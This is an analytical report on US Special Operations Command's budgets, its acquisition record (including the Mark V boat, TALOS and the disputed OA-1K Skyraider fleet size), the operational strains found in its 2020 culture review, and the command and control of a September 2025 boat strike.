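The V-22 Osprey is a tiltrotor, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an airplane. The Marine Corps and the Navy have their own versions. The Air Force has 56 of the special operations version, the CV-22, which carries troops into and out of hostile territory.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Seeks New Gearboxes for CV-22 in ’27 Budget* reports that the Navy leads the V-22 program and funds development of the Navy and Marine versions. For the CV-22, the Air Force pays for "service-common" parts and Special Operations Command pays for special operations systems.

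A U.S. Air Force budget document for fiscal 2007 lists the equipment that an early CV-22 had and the basic aircraft lacked: a radar for following terrain at low altitude, extra fuel tanks and radios, and several devices to detect and confuse enemy missiles and radars. The command is now planning a newer terrain-following radar, Silent Knight, which should help crews fly closer to the ground in defended airspace.

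The table combines the Department of Defense's figures for development and procurement spending on the CV-22. The money pays for upgrades and spares, since the department is no longer buying new CV-22s.

| Fiscal year | Air Force | Special Operations Command | Command's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | $84.0 million | $55.3 million | 40% |
| 2026 (enacted and planned) | $202.2 million | $23.0 million | 10% |
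| 2027 (requested) | $226.5 million | $26.3 million | 10% |

The command's share fell so sharply partly because the Air Force's costs rose. Gearbox failures caused a fatal crash in Japan in 2023 and an expensive accident in New Mexico in 2024, and the Air Force is installing new gearboxes made from better steel. A gearbox is part of the basic aircraft, so the Air Force pays for it even though the CV-22 is a special operations aircraft. Its 2027 request includes $105 million for gearboxes and other reliability modifications.

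Over a longer period, the command paid about as much as the Air Force to develop the CV-22. The Department of Defense's *V-22 Osprey Joint Services Advanced Vertical Lift Aircraft (V-22)* (2019) puts total development spending, including amounts then planned through fiscal 2025, at $688 million for the command and $645 million for the Air Force. The Navy's total was $10.4 billion because the Navy paid for most of the work on the basic aircraft. The command could hardly have afforded to develop an Osprey of its own, but it got one by paying about 6 percent of the total development cost.

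Common and special equipment are not always as easy to separate as the test implies. According to a U.S. Air Force budget document for fiscal 2018, the command and the Air Force jointly paid to correct known faults in the CV-22. For a set of upgrades called Block 20, the Air Force funded the first and third parts and the command funded the second. They seem to have negotiated how to split the costs rather than decided separately whether each component was common or special.

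The proportions are also different for other aircraft. For the MQ-9 Reaper drone, the department's 2027 request has $143.1 million for the Air Force and $105.3 million for Special Operations Command, which plans to buy its own mission kits, sensors and weapons for the aircraft. (The Marine Corps has a larger and separate Reaper budget because it is buying new drones.)

### What is in Major Force Program 11 today

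Most of the command's special operations money is in Major Force Program 11, and most of that goes to running the force. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $10.9 billion for the command's operations and maintenance, up from $9.7 billion the year before, according to the Special Operations Association of America's *Special Operations Budget Increase Request Follows Successes*. It also asked for $2.8 billion for procurement, which brings the total to $13.7 billion before research and construction. The association, an advocacy group, puts the command's overall increase at about $1.5 billion.

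The Department of War's *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026) breaks down the procurement request. (The Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) The largest line is $511 million for "warrior systems", a category of smaller items. Other lines include $37 million for tactical vehicles, $34 million for combat boats, and $9.5 million for CV-22 modifications, which is one of the smallest. The request is about 0.7 percent of what the department wants to spend on procurement in 2027.

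Special operations forces make up about 3 percent of the military and receive less than 2 percent of the defense budget, according to *Statement for the Record* (Anderson and Bradley, 2026). The US military has roughly two million members, counting reserves, so 3 percent would be about 60,000 people. The statement was given to the Senate by Derrick Anderson, the assistant secretary who supervises Special Operations Command, and Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands it. They compared the command's total annual funding to the price of one aircraft carrier.

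The estimate of "less than 2 percent" of the defense budget is reasonable. The $13.7 billion for operations and procurement is just under 1 percent of the $1.45 trillion that the department requested for 2027, and research and construction would raise the share somewhat. But the estimate covers only spending specific to special operations, not the full cost of the forces, because it leaves out most of what the services spend on them.

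SOFX's *Pentagon Requests $75 Billion for Drones, but $53.6 Billion Hinges on Reconciliation* (2026), an article on a trade news site, reports that most of the department's $75 billion request for drones and defenses against them would go to an office under Special Operations Command. That would be several times the command's normal budget, but the money isn't in the command's procurement request, and the "less than 2 percent" figure evidently leaves it out too. It makes more sense to treat the money as a separate, department-wide drone program than as growth in special operations spending, at least until Congress decides how much to approve.

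### What the services still provide

A Navy SEAL is still a sailor. The Navy recruits and pays him, decides his promotions and runs the base where he works. It is also supposed to provide the boots, ammunition and other equipment he needs in common with other sailors. Anderson and Bradley call the services' common equipment and support "indispensable" and write that the military departments provide most of the command's people and capabilities.

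Congress gave the commander only a limited role in managing special operations careers, although complaints about careers had helped bring about the 1986 reform. The commander monitors promotions and coordinates with the military departments on assignments, retention, education and special pay. He or she can tell the Army that it is promoting too few Special Forces officers, but section 167 doesn't give the commander the power to promote them. In December 2022 Congress ordered a review of how the command and the services share responsibility for recruiting, education and promotions, which suggests that lawmakers weren't convinced the arrangement was working.

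No one seems to regularly publish a total of what the services spend on special operations forces. It would be difficult to calculate because a special operations unit may share a hospital, a runway and a supply depot with thousands of other troops.

Assuming an average of $100,000 a year per person in pay and benefits, the services would spend roughly $6 billion a year on 60,000 people. Full-time troops may well cost more than that average, and part-time reservists cost less. The $6 billion would add more than 40 percent to the $13.7 billion in the command's two main accounts. The services also pay for common aircraft, ammunition and bases, so their total contribution is probably well above $6 billion a year.

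The command's independence depends on the services continuing to do all this. If the Air Force retired its C-130s, or the Army missed its recruiting targets for several years, Special Operations Command would have a serious problem that its own budget was never meant to solve.

### Who commands a mission

Suppose armed men take American hostages in West Africa, and a CV-22 based in the United States flies a rescue team there. The Air Force bought the basic aircraft and recruited the pilots. Special Operations Command paid for the special radar and made sure the crew and the team were ready. By default, though, the head of US Africa Command would command the rescue.

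Under section 167(d), the combatant commander "in whose geographic area" a special operations mission takes place commands it, unless the President or the Secretary of Defense directs otherwise. The rule keeps one commander in charge of everything the US military does in a region. Without it, a special operations team could raid a village while the regional commander was negotiating with its leaders.

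Each regional commander has a theater special operations command, such as Special Operations Command Europe. This headquarters plans special operations in the region and coordinates them with other US forces and allies. GAO counts its staff as part of Special Operations Command. So even when a regional commander is in charge of a mission, Special Operations Command has usually supplied both the staff who run it and the troops who carry it out.

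Under the exception, the head of Special Operations Command "shall exercise command of a selected special operations mission" if the President or the Secretary of Defense directs it. Congress left the choice of missions to them, without defining which kinds qualify or limiting how many they may select.

The command arguably has a larger role in employing forces than this suggests. It is a full combatant command, so its head has the same authority over assigned forces as any other combatant commander. Section 167 also makes the commander responsible for "all affairs" of the command relating to special operations activities. Anderson and Bradley told the Senate that the command "retains responsibility for operational execution", which seems to mean running missions.

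That last phrase is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anderson and Bradley were contrasting the command's work with that of the assistant secretary's civilian office, which provides oversight but doesn't conduct operations. They weren't claiming that the command directs missions in place of the regional commanders. In the same statement, they describe the theater headquarters as serving those commanders.

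The broad wording about "all affairs" also has to fit with the specific rule on missions. The command controls spending on special equipment for every special operations unit, including units that belong to someone else, but it needs an order from the President or the Secretary of Defense to take over even one mission in a regional commander's area. By law, then, Special Operations Command is mainly a force provider with an optional role as a force employer. The size of that second role depends on how often a President or Secretary uses the option.

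## How well has Special Operations Command bought its own equipment?

Special Operations Command has often bought small items quickly, especially when it could modify an existing product. It has done worse with new technology and its largest purchases. Nobody has shown that it buys better than the military services would have, because the services' best-known programs are far larger and more complicated.

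The usual argument for the command's purchasing powers is that the people who use the equipment work alongside the people who buy it, so they can explain what they need, try an early version and complain directly if it doesn't work. James Geurts, then the command's head of purchasing, claimed in a 2014 briefing that his own office bought things in "1/10th the time, 1/10th the cost" and with a twentieth of the people.

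### Where the speed comes from

In 2018 the Congressional Research Service examined the command's reputation for buying equipment quickly. It found that special legal powers were not the reason, since the command has no waivers from the purchasing rules that the services follow. It gave much more weight to the small size of the command's purchases. In fiscal 2017 the command had about $2.1 billion for procurement, roughly 1.5 percent of the Department of Defense's total, while the Navy received $5.4 billion for a single class of submarine. The command had no programs in the highest cost category, and the services had about 150.

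Small programs need fewer approvals, and lower-ranking officials can give them. These programs also attract less attention when they go wrong. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, the department must report to Congress when the cost of a major program grows by 15 percent or more. The Research Service gave the example of the Silent Knight radar, then one of the command's largest programs at about $392 million, whose cost could have doubled without triggering a report. Some analysts think this freedom encourages managers to take risks and to drop bad projects early. However, Congress may be slow to notice bad projects that managers don't drop.

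Modifying existing products also saves time. When the command adds equipment to an aircraft that a service has already developed, the service has done the slowest and most expensive part of the work. Putting a new radar on a C-130 should take less time than developing a new tanker, no matter who manages the program.

It is harder to say how much closeness to the users matters. James Smith, who ran the command's purchasing in 2018, said his staff worked in the same headquarters as the people running operations and understood what was urgent. He said operators would often accept an "80 percent" solution if they could have it sooner. This is plausible, because a user in the room can agree to give up a feature that would take another year. But Smith also said the command's ability to move fast "is a function of scale". When the Senate Armed Services Committee praised the command in 2003 as a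 "joint buyer, close to the user", it was also referring to programs below the top cost category.

The Research Service relied heavily on conversations with current and former officials of the command, and it didn't compare delivery times for similar purchases. Its staffing figures allow a rough check on Geurts's claim about people. The command had about 500 of the department's 156,000 acquisition workers, or 0.3 percent, but 1.5 percent of the department's procurement money. It therefore handled about five times as much procurement money per worker as the department as a whole. That ratio overstates the command's efficiency, because the services' staff manage the basic aircraft that the command modifies and run some of its programs.

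A fairer test would compare the command's purchases with small Army, Navy and Air Force projects that also modified existing products. The closest thing to such a test is the case of a boat from the 1990s.

### Boats, missile jammers and flight recorders

The Mark V is a fast boat that carries SEALs to and from a coast. It has a range of more than 600 nautical miles and a top speed above 50 knots, and it fits inside a large transport plane. When the program began in 1992, Special Operations Command chose the Naval Sea Systems Command, the Navy's shipbuilding organization, to manage it. The Navy's managers soon estimated that the first operational boat would take about seven years. Special Operations Command took the program back and set up its own office, which used off-the-shelf technology and went from concept to operation in three years. The builder, Halter Marine, delivered the first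 two boats 18 months after winning the contract, at about $4 million each. Special Operations Command planned to buy 20.

This account comes from a Navy officer's master's thesis, *An Analysis of the United States Special Operations Command's Acquisition Process* (Couture, 1996). It is the best evidence that the command buys quickly, because two organizations considered the same requirement. But the seven years was only an estimate, and Couture heard about it from a contractor in the command's own Mark V office. He doesn't say whether the Navy had the same off-the-shelf design in mind. If the Navy was planning a new design, much of the difference came from the choice of boat.

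The command responded even faster after an MH-47E, a special operations version of the Army's Chinook helicopter, crashed in March 1996. Investigators couldn't determine the cause because the digital cockpit gauges left them little to examine. Within 19 days, the Army's special operations headquarters had asked for flight data recorders, and the command had approved the request, found the money and authorized the program. By November it had delivered recorders for all its MH-47Es and for a second type of helicopter with the same displays. The recorders were an existing product, and the need was obvious. The command's closeness to the users probably helped most at the start, when a service might have spent months deciding whether to pay.

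Couture also describes a device that protects special operations C-130s from heat-seeking missiles. The command joined a $300 million British contract and used $175 million of it for 59 systems, or about $3 million each, including development and installation. The project won a Defense Department award in 1996, partly because working with the British saved money.

The SEALs needed 70 boats of a smaller type, a rigid inflatable. The assorted models they had been using since 1987 had never met their requirements. The command had three builders each deliver a prototype within 16 months of opening the program office, and SEALs and boat crews then took part in five months of trials. The Navy's independent test force was to test the winning boat before full production.

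Couture chose these cases as examples of good practice, and the officer in charge of the command's boat and helicopter programs had arranged the money for his research visit. The dates and quantities are specific enough to be useful, but because the cases were chosen this way, we can learn little from them about how often the command's purchases went well.

The same caution applies to a list of successes that Defense Media Network published in 2009. It includes a modified Humvee that Special Forces began using in 1998, and a rail for attaching sights and lights to a rifle that the regular military later adopted as standard. The most striking example is the MH-47, a version of the Chinook helicopter. In the fall of 2001, only six were available to carry the first Special Forces teams into northern Afghanistan and supply them. A round trip could take 11 hours and three refuelings in the air,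 which an ordinary Chinook could not have managed. The article gives no costs and presents the command's budget as almost entirely beneficial.

A recent case is Havoc Spear, a small cruise missile that the command pursued through a research agreement with the contractor Leidos. A special operations gunship has fired two of the missiles in combat in Africa, according to *AFSOC gunship launches new Havoc Spear cruise missiles at targets in Africa* (Harper, 2026).

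### A midget submarine and a powered suit

The Advanced SEAL Delivery System was a midget submarine meant to bring SEALs close to shore in a dry cabin. Their existing small submersibles were open to the water, which left the SEALs cold and tired before a mission began. The command paid for the new craft and the Navy managed the program, which ran into serious problems with cost, schedule and performance. The builders finished only one boat. A battery fire badly damaged it in November 2008, and the program ended in 2009.

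The submarine program's dates don't support the argument that part of the command's advantage is an ability to "fail faster", although the Congressional Research Service uses the submarine to illustrate it. RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon, published a study of the program's options in 2001. In 2003, GAO published a report whose title said the program needed more oversight. The command and the Navy continued the program for another six years.

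The submarine isn't a clean test of joining user and buyer either, because the Navy was managing it. A quiet, battery-powered submarine with a dry cabin was a much harder engineering problem than the Mark V, which used technology already on the market. Supporters of the command could say that it should have taken over the submarine as it did the Mark V, but there is no particular reason to think that its small purchasing office in Tampa would have solved the problem.

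The command itself came up with the Tactical Assault Light Operator Suit, or TALOS, a motorized suit of armor that journalists nicknamed Iron Man. Admiral William McRaven, who then led the command, announced it in 2013, after a commando died while entering a building to rescue a hostage in Afghanistan. The suit was meant to protect the first person through the door. It would have body armor, sensors, a display, and a motorized frame to carry the weight, and the command wanted a working version by 2018. In 2019 the command acknowledged that its prototype wasn't suitable for close combat and began looking for uses for some of the parts.

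TALOS fits the idea of failing fast better than the submarine does. The command stopped after about six years, before it had bought suits for the force. TALOS was also a research project, and an organization whose research projects never fail is probably too cautious. But the officer who defined the need also controlled the budget, and he publicly promised, within five years, a result that depended on several technologies maturing at once. A skeptical buyer in another organization might have paid for the armor and the sensors and left the motorized frame for later.

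### How the command arrived at 75 aircraft

The best-documented dispute is over Armed Overwatch, the program that produced the OA-1K Skyraider II. The aircraft is a crop duster that the contractor L3Harris fitted with weapons, cameras and radios for use where the enemy has no serious air defenses.

The program grew out of an Air Force plan for light attack planes. In 2019 the Department of Defense transferred a modified version of the plan to the command, along with $1.3 billion. A memorandum that December set a goal of 70 to 75 aircraft. The command settled on 75, chose the L3Harris plane in 2022 and signed a contract worth up to $3 billion. It expected to spend about $2.2 billion through fiscal 2028.

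The command has a formal method for working out how many aircraft it needs. Analysts first use computer models, based on the department's planning scenarios, to see how the command might use each type of aircraft. They then adjust the results for real limits, such as how many forces are available, and finally for risk and outside changes. The fleet has to be larger than the resulting estimate because some aircraft are always in maintenance, training or testing.

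GAO reported in December 2023 that the command had decided on 75 Armed Overwatch aircraft before it analyzed how many it needed. That analysis began to cover the program only in 2021, and its results didn't support the number. In September 2021 the command's own analysts wrote that the aircraft did not improve the force's capabilities and would need a lot of logistical support. In August 2022 they estimated that the command needed fewer aircraft than it had approved that May. GAO added the command's own allowances for training and maintenance to that estimate and still got a fleet "substantially smaller" than 75.

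The command had meanwhile approved planning documents with the figure of 75 three times, in May 2020, January 2021 and May 2022, none of which explained where the number came from. The department had told Congress in March 2020 that 75 aircraft would make the fleet manageable under Air Force standards for dividing planes between operations, training, maintenance and testing. Those standards are a reason to buy more planes than will be deployed, but the total still depends on how many will be deployed, and the command could not give GAO an analysis of that number.

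None of the four outside studies examined how many Armed Overwatch planes the command needed. RAND compared combinations of aircraft and found that pairing the planes with MQ-9 Reaper drones would be more cost-effective than the aircraft in use. The Pentagon's cost assessment office compared the new plane with a modified Reaper. Both studies assumed a fleet of 75. The department's inspector general found that the command had followed the rules for buying aircraft, but that the new plane could not do everything the two surveillance planes it was replacing could do. The department's intelligence office studied surveillance needs for counterterrorism.

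GAO did not say the right number was necessarily lower. The aircraft the command chose was more capable than the one its analysts had modeled, so a smaller fleet might do the same work, or the plane might be useful for more missions and justify a larger fleet. The analysts had also guessed at how crews would use it, because nobody had yet written the tactics. Officials replied that they couldn't write tactics for a plane they didn't have. That is a fair point, but it supports buying a few aircraft and testing them. Conditions had also changed, as the United States had left Afghanistan in 2021 and governments had changed in African countries where the planes might have operated.

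GAO recommended that the command do the missing analysis and, from fiscal 2025 until the analysis was finished, buy only enough aircraft for testing and to keep the production line open. The department agreed to the analysis but only partly agreed to slow its purchases. It said the command also needed planes to train its first crews, and officials warned that a slower schedule might raise the price of each aircraft. GAO replied that the department would have spent about 80 percent of the program's money before the aircraft was ready for its first operations.

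GAO issued a second, classified report in September 2024. According to its unclassified summary, special operations commands saw logistical and operational problems that could make the aircraft hard to deploy, and users said it might not meet their needs. GAO interviewed the theater special operations commands and Air Force Special Operations Command, which flies the planes.

The pilots and the ground teams they are supposed to help seem to want different things. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFSOC’s Skyraider Demos New Sensors, Gains Favor in Congress* reports that officials at Air Force Special Operations Command still say they want all 75 Skyraiders. "Close to the user" is therefore less precise than it sounds, because a buyer can be very close to the pilots but fairly distant from the ground teams.

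### From 75 to 53

The command has cut the purchase twice. In March 2024 it reduced the planned fleet from 75 to 62, citing "resource constraints", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SOCOM Cuts Armed Overwatch Buy from 75 to 62 Aircraft*. The April 2026 budget request lowered it to 53, with two planes in fiscal 2027, four in 2028 and two in 2029. The command said it was moving resources to its "evolving priorities". Procurement would total $1.35 billion, or about $25 million per plane. A spokesperson confirmed that the official requirement is still 75, according to the magazine's *SOCOM Cuts Back on Skyraider, Wants 100 Small Drones to Pair*.

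GAO received the missing analysis in July 2025, more than five years after the command chose how many aircraft to buy. GAO closed its recommendation on the analysis but still listed its recommendation to slow the purchase as open. RAND has since finished a new study of the need for the aircraft. Everstine reports in *SOCOM Again Cuts OA-1K Fleet* that RAND can't release the study because it includes the command's real missions. The public still can't check whether 53 aircraft is a better number than 75.

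By May 2026 L3Harris had delivered 18 OA-1K Skyraider II aircraft and had 45 under contract (Military Embedded Systems, *L3Harris delivers 18 Skyraider II aircraft, targets combat deployment in 2027*, 2026). By July the command had 20 and expected 31 by the end of September (McDonald, *USSOCOM on track to receive 31 OA-1Ks by end of FY 2026*, 2026).

Operational testing, in which ordinary crews try out an aircraft under realistic conditions, was supposed to finish by the end of fiscal 2024. In May 2026 an official said it would begin later that year, according to Hadley's *AFSOC Pushes Forward with OA-1K*. By then the command had ordered 85 percent of the reduced fleet. L3Harris expects the first combat deployment in late 2027, eight years after the original memorandum. That is slow for a modified crop duster, and longer than the seven years the command once refused to wait for a boat.

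*Pilot shut off fuel supply, leading to October 2025 Skyraider II crash* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the Air Force found the plane crash-landed after a student pilot reached for the wrong fuel control. The crash is therefore little evidence about how good the purchase was.

Congress hasn't settled how many more to buy. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee recommended raising the year's funding from about $60 million to $280 million. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed cutting the $60 million to zero and adding money to replace special operations aircraft lost during a rescue in Iran, according to *Lawmakers Move to Replace MC-130s Destroyed in Iran Without Supplemental* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Those bills set policy, but a separate spending bill provides the money. In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft of that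 bill.

### Who challenges the requirement?

Smith's sources had warned in 1993 that commanders who funded their own requirements would not face the questions a service asks before paying. With Armed Overwatch, the command stated the need, approved it, controlled the money and would operate the planes. It could decide on 75 planes without convincing anyone who would rather have spent the money on something else.

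In July 2020 the armed services committees refused to let the department move money into the aircraft program, although Congress later funded it. The command's own analysts doubted the aircraft in 2021, but they worked for the organization that wanted it. GAO objected twice, but it can only recommend. The theater commands also had doubts but had no money to withhold. When the command did shrink the fleet, it cited a limited budget and then changing priorities, not the criticism.

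A 1996 dispute over the CV-22 Osprey shows one benefit of a separate supplier. The Navy office that ran the V-22 program proposed to cap development of the special operations version at $550 million and leave some important systems for later. The contractors wanted $750 million. The head of Special Operations Command threatened to take over his part of the program, Couture writes. A Navy official complained that the command's airmen expected "unconstrained requirements growth that they don't have to pay for". The two sides eventually settled on $560 million, and the Navy kept control. Couture presents this as poor support from a service, and the command did have grounds to worry about delays. But the Navy was usefully questioning which features were worth their price, and nobody outside the command was in a position to do the same for the 75 Skyraiders.

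Separating the people who build forces from those who use them doesn't guarantee good questions about what to buy. The services, like the command, choose their own fleet sizes, and GAO noted that the command's method of analysis resembles the Army's. A service that resists a request may be protecting its own projects, as the Air Force did during the seven years that Southern Command waited for ten small transport planes. If the helicopter crews had needed to win that kind of argument in 1996, they probably would not have had flight recorders by November.

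Having users close by helps the command most with small purchases, where mistakes cost little anyway. When it buys a few prototype boats, SEALs can try them and reject the bad ones before it has spent much. With a fleet of aircraft, it may have to commit most of the money before the first realistic test, so users' opinions arrive too late to change much. Large purchases therefore have a much greater need for scrutiny from outside the command.

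Independent testers can provide some of that challenge, as the Navy's test force was meant to do for the inflatable boats. But GAO has warned that staff cuts since May 2025 at the Pentagon's own independent test office limit the "depth and breadth" of its oversight of weapons across the department, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

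## Did running operations distract Special Operations Command from preparing its forces?

In 2020 Special Operations Command reviewed itself and concluded that it had put operations ahead of training and leadership. The review doesn't prove that the command's power to run missions caused the problem. Regional commanders were in charge of special operations by default, and they would probably have wanted its troops just as much if the command had only trained them.

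### Growth after September 2001

Al Qaeda operated in many countries, but most US commanders overseas were each responsible for one region. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld tried to give Special Operations Command the lead in the war on terrorism because it could work across regional boundaries, according to The Daily Signal. CSIS, a Washington research organization, writes that Special Operations Command became the lead command for all operations against al Qaeda in 2006.

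The command's "lead" role mostly meant planning and coordination. GAO wrote in 2006 that the command had reorganized its headquarters "to coordinate counterterrorism activities". Eight years later the command's head, Admiral William McRaven, told the Senate that its mission was still to provide ready forces "in support of Geographic Combatant Commanders" (McRaven (2014)).

The command grew quickly in the meantime. GAO counted 45,700 personnel in fiscal 2001 and 73,900 in fiscal 2021, a rise of 62 percent. Authorized military positions alone rose from 42,800 in fiscal 2001 to 62,800 in fiscal 2014, also according to GAO. The budget rose from $2.3 billion in 2001 to $13.7 billion in 2020, according to GAO's *U.S. special ops role has expanded*, which is about six times as much, or four times after inflation.

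The command therefore had to recruit, train and equip more people while sending them abroad more often. In its 2006 report, GAO found that the number of special operations troops deployed on operations had greatly increased since fiscal 2000, while the number deployed for training had fallen. This is some of the most direct evidence that operations displaced preparation. GAO writes that troops later deployed more often and for longer, and that training took up so much of their time between deployments that they saw little of their families.

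In 2015 GAO recommended that the Department of Defense look for special operations deployments that it could reduce. GAO found that the department's records on deployed special operations forces were incomplete and used inconsistent terms, which made them a poor basis for choosing which deployments to reduce. The department has since begun regularly collecting information on the special operations forces in each combatant command, and in February 2025 it reported that this work was continuing. GAO counts the recommendation as implemented.

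### McRaven asks for more control

Normally a regional commander asks for forces, and the Secretary of Defense decides whether to send them. McRaven tried to change this after he took over Special Operations Command in 2011. Schmitt, Mazzetti and Shanker reported in *McRaven Seeks Freer Hand in Deployment of Special Operations forces* that he wanted authority to move his forces faster and "outside of normal Pentagon deployment channels". According to internal documents described in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. special forces commander seeks to expand operations* (2012), his plans would make special operations units "the force of choice" against "emerging threats".

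Some of McRaven's requests were more modest than those phrases suggest. According to HeraldNet's *Raid admiral's toughest fight*, one proposal would have let him suggest sending troops where he saw a growing threat, instead of waiting for a regional commander to ask. Other complaints were about ordinary management. The rules could prevent him from speaking to special operations commanders in the field without the regional commander's permission. He was responsible for training and equipping special operations forces, but ExecutiveGov reported that he had no formal authority to do the same for the regional special operations headquarters.

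Regional commanders had reason to be wary, since a commander who is negotiating with a government may not want an admiral in Florida proposing to send commandos there. McRaven's predecessor, Admiral Eric Olson, defended the plan as "not at all about forcing or sneaking" troops into another commander's region, which suggests that critics feared it was. When asked about "empire building" at a public event, McRaven said he was "guilty as charged" if that meant sending excellent forces to the regional commanders, Breaking Defense reported.

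The settlement in early 2013 gave McRaven part of what he wanted. He had asked for more influence over where forces went, but he mainly gained more responsibility for preparing them. The Secretary of Defense assigned the regional special operations headquarters to Special Operations Command, while the regional commanders kept operational control. Special Operations Command Africa, for example, now gets its training and special equipment from Special Operations Command and its missions from Africa Command, so officers there work for both.

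In their 2026 statement to the Senate, Anderson and Bradley were still calling for these headquarters to have more authority, resources and "decision-making space". They also described a study, led by Anderson's civilian office, of how the department divides special operations forces among regions.

### The 2020 review

In response to a series of crimes and scandals, Congress told Special Operations Command to examine its culture, and General Richard Clarke, then its commander, ordered a comprehensive review in August 2019. SOF News' *USSOCOM Report on SOF Culture and Ethics* lists an Army Special Forces major accused of murdering an unarmed Taliban bomb maker, two Special Forces sergeants convicted of smuggling cocaine from Colombia, and SEALs and Marines accused of killing a Green Beret in Mali. Commanders had also sent a SEAL platoon home from Iraq after a drunken Fourth of July party.

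A special operations general led a team of about 20 officers, enlisted troops and civilians. They made 55 week-long visits and interviewed about 2,000 people, from junior enlisted troops to senior officers, according to Army Times' *Special operations has an entitlement problem* (2020). An outside panel of former special operators, defense officials and academics advised them. The team set out to study culture and ethics, but within a few weeks its leader decided that the real breakdown was in leadership, discipline and accountability.

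The command published the results in January 2020. The team did not think there was "a systemic ethics problem", but it found that in some instances the focus on using forces and accomplishing missions was "to the detriment of leadership, discipline and accountability". In a memo to his troops, which KVIA quotes, Clarke wrote more bluntly that the command had "disproportionately focused on SOF employment and mission accomplishment" at the expense of training and developing the force.

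According to the team, regional commanders kept asking for special operations troops, and the command kept agreeing. The resulting pace of deployments made it harder to keep units together and develop leaders. *Spec Ops Culture Sets Conditions 'Favorable for Inappropriate Behavior,' 4-Star Says* (2020) quotes the team as writing that this pace "erodes readiness". Troops also came to value combat deployments "above all other things". Those with combat experience became almost infallible role models, even if they had behaved unprofessionally in combat, according to KSL's *Review finds heavy use of commando forces led to ethics slip*.

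The team recommended 16 actions. A little over a year later the command had changed its force structure and cut deployments significantly, according to *After War Zone Scandals, Special Operators Are Curbing Deployments* (2021). But the team acknowledged in its review that earlier internal studies had reached similar conclusions without ending the problems.

Clarke had little to gain from saying that his command had neglected training, so that admission is fairly credible. The reassuring finding about ethics deserves more caution, because the command was reviewing itself. The team also didn't conduct similar interviews in regular infantry units that had been to war as often, so it's hard to know how much of the problem was specific to special operations.

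### War or structure?

Clarke mainly blamed the length of the wars. He said in the U.S. Army's *Review finds no systemic ethical problems in Special Ops* that "nearly 20 years of continuous conflict" had unbalanced a culture with a "bias toward action". The timing supports him, because the command had held both roles since 1987 but the strain the review described had built up since 2001.

Services that provide forces but don't employ them have also struggled to refuse missions that cut into training. In 2017 two Navy destroyers based in Japan, the Fitzgerald and the John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. The Navy's own review found that heavy demand for ships had reduced training, and it criticized a "can-do" culture.

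Some evidence also weighs against Clarke's explanation. The review blamed the command's willingness to accept missions as well as the demand for them. An organization that earns its reputation in combat has less reason to refuse a deployment than one that only trains people. McRaven's plans, for example, were meant to make special operations forces the first choice for more missions. Before taking charge of the whole force, both he and Admiral Frank Bradley, the present commander, led Joint Special Operations Command, which handles the most sensitive missions.

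The pressure also outlasted the war in Afghanistan. Bradley told the Senate Armed Services Committee in April 2026 that special operations forces were "more in demand today than we ever have been" (*To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command*, 2026). Senator Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, said the administration was deploying them at an "unsustainable pace". He cited the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a campaign of strikes on suspected drug boats, and operations across the Middle East and Africa. Special operations and cyber forces were also fighting in the war with Iran.

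Bradley and Reed were both interested witnesses, since Bradley was asking for money and Reed objected to some of the missions. But the budget had not kept up with the workload. Bradley's predecessor, General Bryan Fenton, had reported a 14 percent fall in buying power, and Bradley said the budget had been flat for five years before an increase of nearly $2 billion in 2026. Bradley also said that the force was healthy and getting stronger every day.

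Anderson and Bradley write in their statement that when the command can't afford everything, "operational readiness and mission execution take precedence", though modernization remains a critical priority. This policy doesn't neglect preparation, since readiness is part of preparing a force, but it favors this year's missions over the equipment that troops will need in ten years. A service has to make the same choice, but it doesn't run the missions that compete for the money.

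Special Operations Command has also been criticized for how it cares for its people. In October 2026 the Defense Department's inspector general found that Naval Special Warfare Command, which prepares the SEALs, had failed to identify and treat traumatic brain injuries (Ceder, 2026, *Naval Special Warfare Command failed to identify, treat TBI in service members*). This was a failure to look after the force, but it doesn't follow that operations caused it by distracting the command.

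High demand for special operations forces, and a culture that welcomed it, probably did more harm to the command's preparation of its forces than its legal power to run missions did. Whatever roles the law gave it, the command would have needed the will to refuse requests and a Secretary of Defense who supported it.

### Control over the use of force

Besides the risk of distraction, letting one organization both prepare secret units and command them may mean that fewer people outside it get a chance to object to a mission.

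Operations under Section 127e of Title 10 are one place to look for signs of such distraction. The law lets the Secretary of Defense spend up to $100 million a year on foreign forces, irregular groups or individuals that support American special operations against terrorism. A US team can use the money to work through local fighters in a country where few Americans know that US troops are present.

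Most of the controls on section 127e are outside Special Operations Command. The Secretary can't delegate the decision to fund a program, the US ambassador must agree, and the department must notify congressional committees. The public rarely learns enough to judge how well these controls work. But the authority belongs to the Secretary, who could use it even if the command only trained troops, so section 127e is a reason to worry more about secrecy than about one command both preparing forces and running operations.

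The clearest test of the joined roles so far is an attack on a boat.

### The strike of September 2, 2025

On September 2, 2025, US forces attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean. The administration said the boat was carrying drugs and its crew belonged to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The first strike left two men clinging to the wreck. About 45 minutes later, a second strike killed them. The two strikes killed 11 people in all.

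Hegseth signed an order in August directing special operations forces to sink suspected drug boats and kill their crews, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025). He had the authority to approve the attack and gave the go-ahead to Bradley, then the head of Joint Special Operations Command. Bradley directed the mission from Fort Bragg, North Carolina, and members of SEAL Team 6 carried it out. The Pentagon confirmed that Bradley decided on the second strike and said that he acted within his authority (Olay, 2025, *Pentagon Provides Update on Operation Southern Spear*). Bradley took over Special Operations Command a month after the strike.

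The mission should by default have belonged to Southern Command, which is responsible for the Caribbean and was then led by Admiral Alvin Holsey. Government officials told The Intercept (2025) that the department had effectively sidelined him while special operations forces fought in his region. Newser's *Commander retires without addressing boat strikes*, which summarizes a New York Times report, gives a similar account and adds that Holsey had raised concerns about whether the strikes were legal. The Pentagon called this "a total lie". Holsey retired early that December and gave no reason.

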